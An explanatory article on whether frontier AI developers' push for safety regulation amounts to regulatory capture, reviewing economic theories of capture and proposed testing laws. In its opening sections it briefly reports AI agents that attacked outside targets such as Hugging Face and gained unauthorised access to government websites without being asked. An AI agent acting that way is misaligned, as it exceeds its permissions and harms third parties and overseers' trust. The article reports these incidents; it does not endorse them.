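# Regulatory capture of AI oversight by frontier developers, and how to tell it from shared interests

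## The companies, the overseers and the accusation of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Scholars developed the idea by studying older industries such as railways and airlines. Critics now apply it to artificial intelligence, where a few companies build the most capable systems and also lobby, advise and inform the bodies that oversee them. The charge is hard to test because a company and a regulator can want the same rule for separate reasons, and a rule that suits the company may still be a good one.

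### Who builds the models and who watches

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Five American companies matter most in December 2026. OpenAI, run by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT-6 Astra model. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees and run by Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models and went public in November. Google builds its Gemini models at its Google DeepMind laboratory. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has released many of its models for anyone to download and alter. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate and that the other three will struggle to catch up.

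An *oversight body* is any public or private organisation that sets standards for these companies, tests their models or enforces rules on them. The main American tester is CAISSI, a centre in the Commerce Department that was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and CAISI until autumn 2026. Congress has given it no power to stop a model's release. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer-protection law on AI companies as it does on any others. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are safety statutes for developers of very large models.

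The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, but only those that companies choose to hand over. In September Anthropic chose not to hand over Claude Mythos 5.1. The law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) called this a first for a major model. Private organisations also do some of the testing, chiefly METR, a non-profit whose independence is disputed.

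### Amodei, Sacks and the antitrust waiver

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, so that safety work has time to catch up. Two developments had convinced him. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had attacked outside targets during a test without being asked to, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

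His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of lasting access as its employees, to check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to negotiate terms with authoritarian ones.

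The agreement between companies conflicts with competition law, which forbids rivals from agreeing to limit production. Amodei wrote that the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI adviser who now co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, replied the next day in a post that Townhall printed in full in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). His advice was to "go ahead". He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI hold a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frighten them. He added that they also have business reasons to slow down, because they would face lawsuits if their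 products enabled a serious cyberattack and because customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. In his view, a company that makes its restraint depend on a waiver and its preferred approval process is bargaining. Sacks wrote that if the two companies did not slow down unprompted, the public would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

He had been saying so for a year. In October 2025 he accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti (2025) reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. In August 2026 he compared the kind of testing agency that Amodei favours to a driver-licensing office, with models queuing while China pulls ahead (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*).

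Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, objected on competition grounds. On 15 September he said that companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He gave this as his own view and did not name Anthropic. A month earlier he had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), so in his view there was competition to lose. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made much the same complaint, though he has a stake in the answer too.

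Even OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for a waiver to talk to its rivals and had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Several antitrust experts pointed out that US authorities already let rivals share information on cybersecurity. However, most of the legal trouble comes from agreeing how fast to build, rather than from sharing information about a danger. By 7 October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* was reporting that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A narrow waiver for conversations would be of little use to a cartel, but a broad one would let the leading firms agree on their pace, which could be worth a lot of money to them whether or not it improved safety.

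On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for binding law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. By then the developers had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress had passed nothing. He proposed that companies assess risks before training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and that government agencies or licensed third parties test it, with power to block it. Every frontier company would have to host embedded evaluators. Companies could not use a significantly more capable model to help build its successors for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. An agency such as CAISSI would also set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed one before its developer had the matching safeguards.

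Sacks repeated the charge, writing that these "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (quoted by Axios and reprinted by Ya Libnan). He also wrote that the scheme would fail for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

### One record, two readings

Amodei's side has a plain reply: the danger is real, and the rules would fall on the companies that ask for them.

Evidence for the first half also comes from outside Anthropic. Fladgate's round-up for September covers OpenAI's disclosures that its agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States, and its decision to cancel an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had failed internal safety tests. In 2025 Albergotti, an experienced reporter who covers technology for Semafor, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", though that is one reporter's opinion. Sacks's advice to slow down unilaterally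 also doesn't fully address the problem. Amodei thinks one company backing out of a voluntary promise is enough to put the public at risk, which is a reason to want a law even if one's own company behaves well.

In June Anthropic published a framework for regulating frontier AI alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. (FLOP are floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, and their total is the usual measure of how much computing went into a model.) Few start-ups come near either sum. In November Amodei again wrote that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier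 companies".

This helps him less than it seems to. If the audits and reports cost $10 million a year, a company just over the line, with $500 million in revenue, would spend 2 per cent of its revenue on them, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.02 per cent. Rules can therefore bind the companies that ask for them and still hurt their nearest rivals far more, which is what Sacks alleges. Exempting all small developers would not fully solve the problem either, because safety advocates have long warned that small models which anyone can download and customise carry risks of their own.

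Much of the rest of the record can be read either way. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) that Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model in research on future ones, while Amodei wants the statute to require 60 to 90 days. A suspicious reader sees a company asking more of its rivals than of itself. But a company that waits alone falls further behind its rivals each day, so an honest advocate would also choose a short voluntary wait and a long compulsory one.

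Anthropic also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) for its next model from November to January. Amodei said the delay would give the company time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. A critic whose post appears in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) called it a missed deadline presented as restraint. Outsiders can't tell from the delay alone who is right. Anthropic's refusal to give Mythos 5.1 to AISI is ambiguous in the same way. It looks bad because the company's chief executive was calling for outside evaluators that same month, and it is also a fair example of why voluntary testing needs a law behind it.

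Amodei has more or less granted the point. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes an exchange in which the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed Anthropic decisions that looked self-serving, including $500 billion in computing deals and a new safety policy that dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it could not give assurance about risk. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, such as delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China, then said that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each of those too.

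In September, Sacks accused the companies of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Erick Erickson, in a Townhall column whose prose he admits was mostly Claude's, argued that a big company can easily afford an audit, while its liability grows with what its products do. But Amodei wrote in his November essay, as quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that safety law should not weaken existing liability and that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits. This is modest evidence against this version of the capture charge, because an essay does not bind companies as a statute would.

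The innocent explanation of all this is *interest alignment*, meaning that the industry and the overseer would have agreed even if the industry had never tried to influence anyone. Airlines and aviation regulators, for example, both want safe aircraft, and no airline has to lobby for that. Some of the demand for AI rules also looks independent of Anthropic. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI, which goes well beyond the position of Amodei, who calls even a pause infeasible and undesirable. Erickson would answer that Anthropic's investors fund much of the movement behind such demands. His column does not establish that, but funding records could help test it.

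### Two opposite charges

People who accuse AI companies of capture often mean opposite things. *Weakening capture* leaves rules absent, lax or unenforced. *Entry-barring capture* produces strict rules whose costs fall hardest on smaller or newer rivals. Sacks and Ferguson allege entry-barring capture. Critics who want stronger outside rules worry about weakening capture. Karpf (2026), for example, asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race it wants to slow.

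In October both camps attacked the same document. Anthropic had turned its June framework into a draft bill and shown it to a few congressional offices, and a copy reached the press. On 17 October Sacks complained that the draft reached too far. Its threshold of 10^25 FLOP would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, he said in a post carried by 24/7 Wall St. in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). According to another post, which Hot Air reprinted, today's leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's threshold, and California and New York had both set theirs at 10^26. The draft's threshold would cover few start-ups if the revenue and spending conditions of the June framework also apply, but without those conditions it would cover more every year as computing gets cheaper.

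Three days later Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported the opposite complaint from AI safety advocates, who thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. They objected that the Commerce Department could not block a model by itself and would have to ask a federal court, with an independent evaluator's assessment in support, and that the bill would override parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that any override should be narrow and that the company would rewrite the language to leave the states more room. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi considered this better than nothing but still unacceptable. By the end of November Amodei was arguing that federal law should mainly set minimum standards, with states free to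 go further in most areas.

Pressure to weaken oversight also comes through ordinary lobbying. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants a single national standard in place of state AI laws, and in May it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill. He signed it anyway (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

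Evidence that a company weakened a bill can count against the charge that it used the bill to keep out competitors, and vice versa. If a court will almost never grant a request to block a model, the blocking power protects the public poorly, but it does not keep start-ups out of the market either. If audits are burdensome enough to deter new entrants, it is hard to call them lax. Both charges can be true of one bill only if they concern different parts of it. For example, a bill could combine reporting duties that a newcomer can barely afford with a blocking power that is never used against the leading developer. A critic who counts every lax clause as weakening and every strict one as a barrier to entry will find capture in any bill that Congress could write, so the accuser has to say which clause the company changed and whether the change made it laxer or stricter.

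## How capture is supposed to work

Someone who alleges capture and can name the clause a company changed still has to explain how the company got its way. Economists and legal scholars have proposed several mechanisms since 1971. These differ in what the industry gives its regulator, and they don't all lead to the same kind of rule.

### Five firms against a hundred million citizens

The best-known account comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but the idea is still associated with him.

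In Stigler's account, an industry buys the use of the state's power to coerce, which no company has on its own. The seller is a political party, which needs votes and resources. The industry supplies these through campaign contributions, executives who raise funds, jobs for party workers and efforts to rally supporters.

An industry might use that power to get a cash subsidy, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products (as butter producers wanted to do with margarine) or fix prices. Stigler thought industries would usually rather control entry than receive cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. Airlines and trucking were among his main examples. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since it was created in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies fell from about 21,000 in 1944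 to about 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they carried grew enormously.

It may seem odd that voters tolerate regulatory capture. Suppose a rule would give five firms $100 million each and cost 100 million citizens $10 each. The public would lose $1 billion while the firms gained $500 million, and informed voters would easily defeat the rule.

If $5 million of lobbying raises the rule's chances by ten percentage points, it is worth $10 million to each firm, so a single rational firm would pay for all of it if it had to. If the five firms split the cost, each pays $1 million for an expected gain of $10 million. A citizen can save at most $10 by defeating the rule. Reading the proposal takes an hour, which most people value at more than $10, and a letter to Congress has perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of changing the result, which makes it worth a thousandth of a cent. A rational citizen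 therefore spends nothing to oppose the rule and probably never hears of it.

The citizens would do better to pool their money, because cutting the rule's chances by ten points is worth $100 million to them together. But that is only a dollar each, and someone would have to collect it from people who gain just as much if they let others pay. Five firms are also tempted to let others pay, but they can easily see which of them hasn't paid. According to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the conclusion that more compact groups organise more successfully. Stigler called it only a plausible conjecture that concentrated industries can put more into a campaign for legislation.

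His evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the railway. The rule had no obvious purpose other than to serve the railways' interests. But when he tested which occupations obtained licensing laws early, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) thought the economists' version of capture theory was the most promising one, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and its supporting research.

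Stigler's theory mainly predicts capture that bars entry, and frontier AI is concentrated enough to fit it, since five companies each have billions at stake. Those who would pay for a barrier to entry fit the theory less well, because they include start-ups, software companies and other large business customers, many of which have lobbyists too. Stigler expected such organised opposition to weaken, delay or prevent a regulation.

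### Why nobody gets everything

Stigler knew that even successful industries got less than they wanted. When the government shared out quotas for imported oil in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Small firms have votes and sympathetic politicians, so they do better in politics than in the market. Under Stigler's theory, we should expect favours for small firms that already exist, so an exemption for small AI developers is not evidence against it.

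In 1976 Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, made compromise central to the theory. In his model, a politician sets the price to win the most support. Support rises with the industry's profit and falls as consumers pay more, so the politician chooses the price at which a further increase would lose as much support from consumers as it gained from the industry.

Suppose a product costs $10 per unit to make, and buyers purchase 50 units minus one for every dollar of its price. A monopolist would charge $30, sell 20 units and make $400. At $29 it would sell 21 units and make $399. The cut costs the firm $1 and saves its existing buyers $20, so a politician who controls the price will make it if he gives consumers even a tenth of the weight he gives the firm. Each further $1 cut reduces the firm's profit by more than the last. He will stop well above $10 if an organised industry gives him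 more support for each dollar of profit than scattered consumers give him for each dollar saved.

Peltzman's theory predicts a rule somewhere between what the companies want and what their critics want, without favouring either capture that weakens rules or capture that bars entry. Anthropic's October draft looks like such a compromise, since it gave the government a power to block models but made it go to court first. However, consumers can see a price but can't see whether a clause has cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, so a politician may win few votes by reducing that risk. If so, the compromise on AI would lean towards the companies until an accident made the risk visible.

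Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Peltzman's later, softer reading of Stigler, in which rules that do more good than harm can still protect incumbents. For example, proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large firms can afford it far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but the costs they imposed drove many smaller banks out of the market. Sacks could therefore be right about who would gain from an AI testing law even if Amodei is right that the country needs one.

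### The industries that lost their protection

Stigler's two main examples, airlines and trucking, soon became a problem for his theory. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, ending most of the controls on entry and prices that he had described. Most airlines and trucking companies fought the change. They were organised and had a lot to lose, but Congress still passed reforms whose benefits went largely to scattered travellers and shoppers.

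Defenders of the theory reply that the protection had stopped being worth much. Airlines that could not compete on fares competed with extra flights and better meals, and their staff took some of the remaining profit in wages, so by 1978 the companies had less to defend. This argument fits airlines better than trucking, where licences still sold for high prices until Congress opened the market. Even in the airlines' case, some executives wanted their old protection back. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the FTC, wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that some of them were looking for relief from the uncertainty of unregulated prices.

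Ideas seem to have mattered more than Stigler allowed. Economists had long complained that the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and trucks, favoured the railways. Stigler thought this was as pointless as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries, because only a change in the commission's political support could change its behaviour. But economists had also criticised the regulation of airlines and trucking for years, and politicians of both parties eventually took up their arguments.

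Critics also object that Stigler generalised from unusual industries. In most of his cases an agency set prices, handed out quotas or issued licences, so an industry could make a lot of money by controlling the agency. But the environmental and safety agencies that the federal government set up around 1970 covered many industries at once, and business mostly resisted them. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five core weaknesses in Stigler's article.

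Frontier AI falls between the two kinds. A few firms dominate it, as in Stigler's cases, but the argument for regulating it is about safety, and no American body issues licences to build or release a frontier model. Under Amodei's November proposal, an agency could block a model, so it would have something to grant or refuse, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did. Control of that agency would be worth much more to a developer than influence over CAISI is today.

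### What the regulator learns and what it can't digest

In Stigler's account, politicians sell favours openly, and voters don't find it worth their while to notice. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, studied a regulator that hides information. Their model has a regulated firm, an agency that supervises it and a Congress that supervises the agency. The firm knows its own costs and Congress doesn't. The agency sometimes learns them and can hide them from Congress.

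Suppose a firm's costs are either $60 million or $100 million, and Congress has to pay enough to keep it running in both cases. Without a report from the agency, Congress pays $100 million, so a firm whose true costs are $60 million keeps the other $40 million. That firm would give the agency's staff favours worth up to $40 million, such as well-paid jobs later, in return for claiming that they had found nothing. In this model, the staff can hide evidence but can't forge it.

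Congress can reward the agency for reporting, or it can reduce the amount at stake by choosing contracts that mostly reimburse a firm's costs. Under such a contract, a firm gains little from its secret and will pay little to protect it, though it also has less reason to be efficient. Laffont and Tirole also rejected Stigler's idea that the group willing to pay most captures the regulator. In their model, an interest group has more power when it gains from Congress's ignorance, because it can pay the agency to stay silent. A group that wants the truth to come out has nothing comparable to buy, since Congress already wants the agency to report.

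Applied to AI, this theory describes capture that weakens regulation. A tester with early access to a model learns things that legislators can't see for themselves. If it found a dangerous ability and kept quiet, the rules would be laxer than they should be. But the theory assumes that the agency can inspect a firm without its consent. A developer that can decline a test, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AISI, doesn't need to buy the tester's silence.

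Some newer models of capture are closer to voluntary testing. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) reviews work in which an agency moves towards an industry's views because the industry would otherwise share less of what it knows. The two sides exchange no favours, and the agency may even make better decisions than it would without the industry's information. AISI depends on developers' cooperation in this way, but that doesn't show that it has ever softened a finding.

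An agency can also receive more information than it can use. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) described how this happens when American agencies write rules. The law requires an agency to consider every comment on a proposed rule, and each technical objection could become the basis of a lawsuit. Agencies can't limit the length of comments as courts do with briefs, so a rich company can keep sending studies, letters and petitions. Public-interest groups run short of money and specialists and drop out, which leaves the agency's staff dealing with one side's experts.

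Wagner describes an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on wood preserving. About 267 people and groups commented on it, but only three groups took part in the court case that followed. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had been very active earlier but stayed out of the lawsuit, which undercut positions they had won. In a set of EPA air-pollution rules where industry sent most of the comments, the agency made an average of over ten changes that weakened each rule and about two that strengthened it.

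In this account, officials need not want anything from the industry. Wagner thought the mechanism worked even on staff determined to resist, and even when the companies had no plan to overwhelm them. Without such a plan, it would not count as regulatory capture in the strict sense, which requires intent, but the public would be no better off.

Her evidence points to capture that weakens rules. Frontier AI is technical enough for information capture to work, and the developers hold most of the data. But it works best when few people are watching. Major newspapers covered fewer than 15 per cent of the air-pollution rules, so campaigners had little success to show their donors. Disputes over AI safety get plenty of coverage, at least when they concern whole bills and unreleased models. A technical standard for running evaluations might get much less.

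Sometimes an industry can weaken a rule without sending the agency anything. Groll and O'Halloran modeled an agency that proposes a rule and an industry that then lobbies to weaken it. The strictness of the final rule is x = x_A − β/(2α), where x = 0 means no regulation. x_A is the strictness the agency wants, β is how much the agency suffers from each unit of lobbying, and α measures how costly lobbying is for the industry.

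Suppose the agency wants a strictness of 10, β is 20 and α is 2. The agency proposes 7.5, and the industry lobbies it down to 5. If lobbying becomes half as costly, so that α falls to 1, the agency proposes no regulation at all and the industry spends nothing. An investigator who looked only at lobbying would then find none, even though the industry got everything it wanted. The model assumes that the industry's ideal is no regulation, so it can describe capture that weakens rules but not a company that asks for strict ones.

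### Regulators who come to agree

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) asked why American bank regulators had sided with the banks so often before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. All four main banking agencies, for example, had relaxed the capital rules for the complex securities that later collapsed. Kwak thought that many officials had sincerely believed that free financial markets were good for the public. He attributed this belief to what he called *cultural capture*, which works through identity, status and relationships.

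People trust those they see as members of their own group. In experiments, they gave more money to fellow members even when the researchers had formed the groups at random. People also defer to status. In one study, players in a bargaining game offered more money to those labelled "stars", supposedly for their scores in a trivia quiz, though the label was assigned more or less at random. People find it harder, too, to act against someone they meet regularly.

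Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by the team setting up a new consumer protection bureau. When a company executive introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the team, the person replied, "No, I'm one of you," despite working for the institution's existing regulator.

The industry doesn't pay directly for cultural capture, and the resulting policy depends on what people in the industry believe. Bankers believed in light regulation, so cultural capture produced lax rules. In AI, it could produce either lax or strict ones. Officials who admire a company that thinks AI is very dangerous might write strict rules that suit that company and burden its rivals.

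Kwak expected these influences to matter most where a subject is complex and an agency has little capacity to handle it, which describes AI oversight well. The bank regulators he wrote about had rarely joined their agencies to protect consumers. He contrasted them with EPA staff, who probably arrive with strong views about protecting the environment. People who take jobs testing AI models for dangerous abilities presumably resemble the EPA staff more, which could make them resist a developer that plays down the risks. It might also draw them towards Anthropic, whose safety researchers share their worries and often know them personally.

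The theory is very hard to test. The laboratory games last about an hour and involve small sums, so they are very different from years of work in an agency. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) fully conceded the problem of identifying the effect, because regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes. His own bank case might fail the standard of proof for capture set by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the book in which his chapter appeared. Scholars also haven't agreed on what the term covers. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 works, found seven descriptions and ten mechanisms.

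### Bootleggers and Baptists

The title of Yandle's 1983 article, "Bootleggers and Baptists," refers to two groups that supported bans on selling alcohol. Baptists thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, earned more when legal sellers had to close, according to a review from the Independent Institute. The two groups never had to meet for politicians to get a respectable reason for the law from the Baptists and support from the bootleggers.

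The bootleggers in Yandle's own work were ordinary companies and unions. In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025) reprints, he wrote that industry and labour want "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses". A carefully written regulation can give them this while the public believes that it serves only the common good. Sacks and Ferguson suspect almost exactly this. Yandle's account predicts entry-barring capture, because a bootlegger gains nothing from a ban that the police don't enforce against the liquor shops. Yandle has also applied the idea to AI. Reason's page of his articles, *Bruce Yandle*, lists one on the "Baptists and bootleggers" problem in AI regulation.

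AI policy has campaigners who fear a catastrophe and companies that would gain if their rivals struggled with the cost of compliance, but in Yandle's theory the moral and financial motives belong to different people. Amodei makes the moral case for regulation and also runs a company that might profit from it, so what he supports doesn't show which group he belongs to. The campaigners and the company also wanted different laws in October, when safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft for making a dangerous model harder to stop, whereas Baptists and bootleggers both wanted liquor stores closed.

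In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". It leaves out whether the Baptists are right. If an AI model really could help someone make a biological weapon, the public would want a law against releasing it, no matter who profited from that law.

Moral arguments can also support lax rules. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a reassessment by an economist who served in several administrations, found the pattern everywhere, but which moral arguments succeed varies greatly between administrations. Under Trump, one of the most successful has been that America must not fall behind China. Many people sincerely believe this, and it also greatly helps any developer that doesn't want its models tested.

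## What would separate capture from shared interests

Congress might reject mandatory testing of AI models because developers lobbied against it, or it might do so out of fear of China, even if no company had lobbied. A developer that opposed testing gets what it wanted in both cases, so the rejection alone doesn't show that the company captured Congress.

In a note published in 1975, Stigler wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects", which implies that a rule was probably meant to benefit whoever gains from it. But the economist Roger Noll pointed out that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will almost always find some. By Stigler's method, a strict AI safety law would look like capture because it would help the companies that are best at safety, and a lax one would look like capture because it would help those that are worst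 at it.

### What an accuser has to show

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the Harvard Business School professor David Moss tried to set a higher standard. They defined capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, whether in the law itself or in how officials apply it.

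They ask three things of anyone who alleges capture:

1. The accuser must give a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. The accuser must show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. The accuser must show that the industry acted with the intent of causing this shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

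Almost every company has a motive to capture its regulator, so a motive isn't enough to show capture, and neither is benefiting from a rule. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it, and he presumed that they now valued the limit as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limit might have survived because federal rules are hard to change, or because the public supported it. Similarly, a developer that already tests its models thoroughly would have less reason to oppose a testing law, whether or not it wanted to hurt its rivals.

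Even a document that looks incriminating may prove little. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older. Scholars have quoted this letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but it is only a prediction by someone who may have had an interest. A leaked message in which an AI lobbyist boasted about a bill would have the same weakness.

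Few cases meet all three requirements. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator in Stigler's account, comes closest in America, but even there they found the airlines' intent and action hard to prove. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture, because companies rarely write down that they mean to harm the public, but they think false accusations are currently the bigger problem. They count cultural capture, in which officials come to think like the industry, only if the firms deliberately set out to change how officials think.

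AI developers are unusual in that some of their actions are easy to document. If Congress passed Anthropic's October draft, the company's role would already be clear. Anyone alleging capture would still have to show that the bill was worse for the public than what Congress would otherwise have passed, and that Anthropic had intended that result.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose a testing law prevents $10 billion of harm a year and costs $4 billion. If lobbying cuts the harm prevented to $7 billion, the law still has a net benefit of $3 billion a year, and Congress should repair it. If lobbying cuts the harm prevented to $2 billion, the law costs $2 billion a year more than it saves, and Congress should repeal it or start again. Evidence that Anthropic had skewed one clause of a safety law in its favor would therefore not show that the country would be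 better off without the law.

### How a neutral regulator can favour big companies

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, showed mathematically that a regulator can favour large, established firms even if it wants nothing from any company and applies the same rule to all of them. He had in mind the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines.

In his model, the regulator watches the results of trials and decides when to approve a drug. Patients and the manufacturer want a quick approval. But if the drug turns out to be dangerous, the regulator loses its reputation for protecting the public, and withdrawing the drug won't restore it. Waiting is valuable because another month of trials may reveal a danger. The regulator therefore approves a drug only once the expected benefits exceed both the expected harm and the value of what it could still learn.

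That value depends on how uncertain the regulator is. After t months of trials, its uncertainty about a drug's danger, measured as a variance, is

S(t) = 1 / (1/V + t/σ²)

V is the initial uncertainty and σ² is the random noise in the trials. V has two parts, since some drugs are more dangerous than others and some companies are more careful. A regulator that has reviewed dozens of a company's drugs already knows roughly how careful that company is.

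Suppose each part of V equals 1 and σ² equals 4. A newcomer starts with V = 2, and the regulator needs six months of trials to reduce its uncertainty to 0.5. A company that the regulator knows thoroughly starts with V = 1 and needs only four months. The established company can expect a faster approval without any favouritism. Within limits, this is true even of a company with a worse safety record than average, because the regulator already knows how bad that record is.

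Established firms have a second advantage because they tend to enter new markets first. If 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures half of them, a second drug that works equally well can cure only 25,000 of the remaining 50,000. Carpenter assumes that patients who already have a working treatment stop pressing the agency for another. Fewer people therefore demand the second drug, and the agency takes longer to approve it.

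Carpenter's model would apply to AI if Congress gave CAISI the blocking power that Amodei proposed in November. After a few years, its staff would know how Anthropic and OpenAI test their models and how far to trust their reports. They would have to learn this from scratch about a start-up, so it would wait longer for a decision. That longer wait would arise even if the staff were completely honest, though Sacks could cite it as proof of capture.

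The two explanations make some different predictions. If familiarity explains the advantage of large firms, most or all of it should disappear among firms that have made the same number of applications. A firm's safety record should also affect its treatment, which capture theory doesn't predict. Carpenter cites a study by Mary Olson of drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, in which firms with more applications got faster approvals. This fits his model, but firms with more employees also got faster approvals, so the study doesn't rule out capture. Carpenter didn't claim to rule it out, and in his model a company's political influence and its early arrival in a market reinforce each other.

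### Lobbying people who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their time on their allies, whereas they would focus on undecided politicians if lobbying worked by changing minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by treating lobbying as a gift of labour. Influencing a law takes work, and legislators have too little time and staff for all the issues they care about. A lobbyist supplies research, political intelligence and drafting to a legislator who already shares the lobbyist's goals.

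Suppose a senator's staff have 100 hours a month, which she splits equally between AI safety and rural hospitals. An AI company that agrees with her about safety supplies analysis and draft clauses that would have taken her staff 30 hours. Her office can now do 80 hours' worth of work on AI without taking time from rural hospitals. Her opinions haven't changed and she owes the company nothing, but to an outsider she may seem to be working for it.

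This explains several facts that are hard to square with the view that lobbyists buy votes. One careful study found that farm groups gained votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180, and on the 1990 bill by $130. Hall and Deardorff remark that at such prices legislators were practically giving their votes away. Think tanks and charities with no money to contribute also get plenty of access to Congress, which makes sense if legislators want help. Hall and Deardorff allow that lobbyists may sometimes buy or change votes, but say the conditions for it are relatively uncommon.

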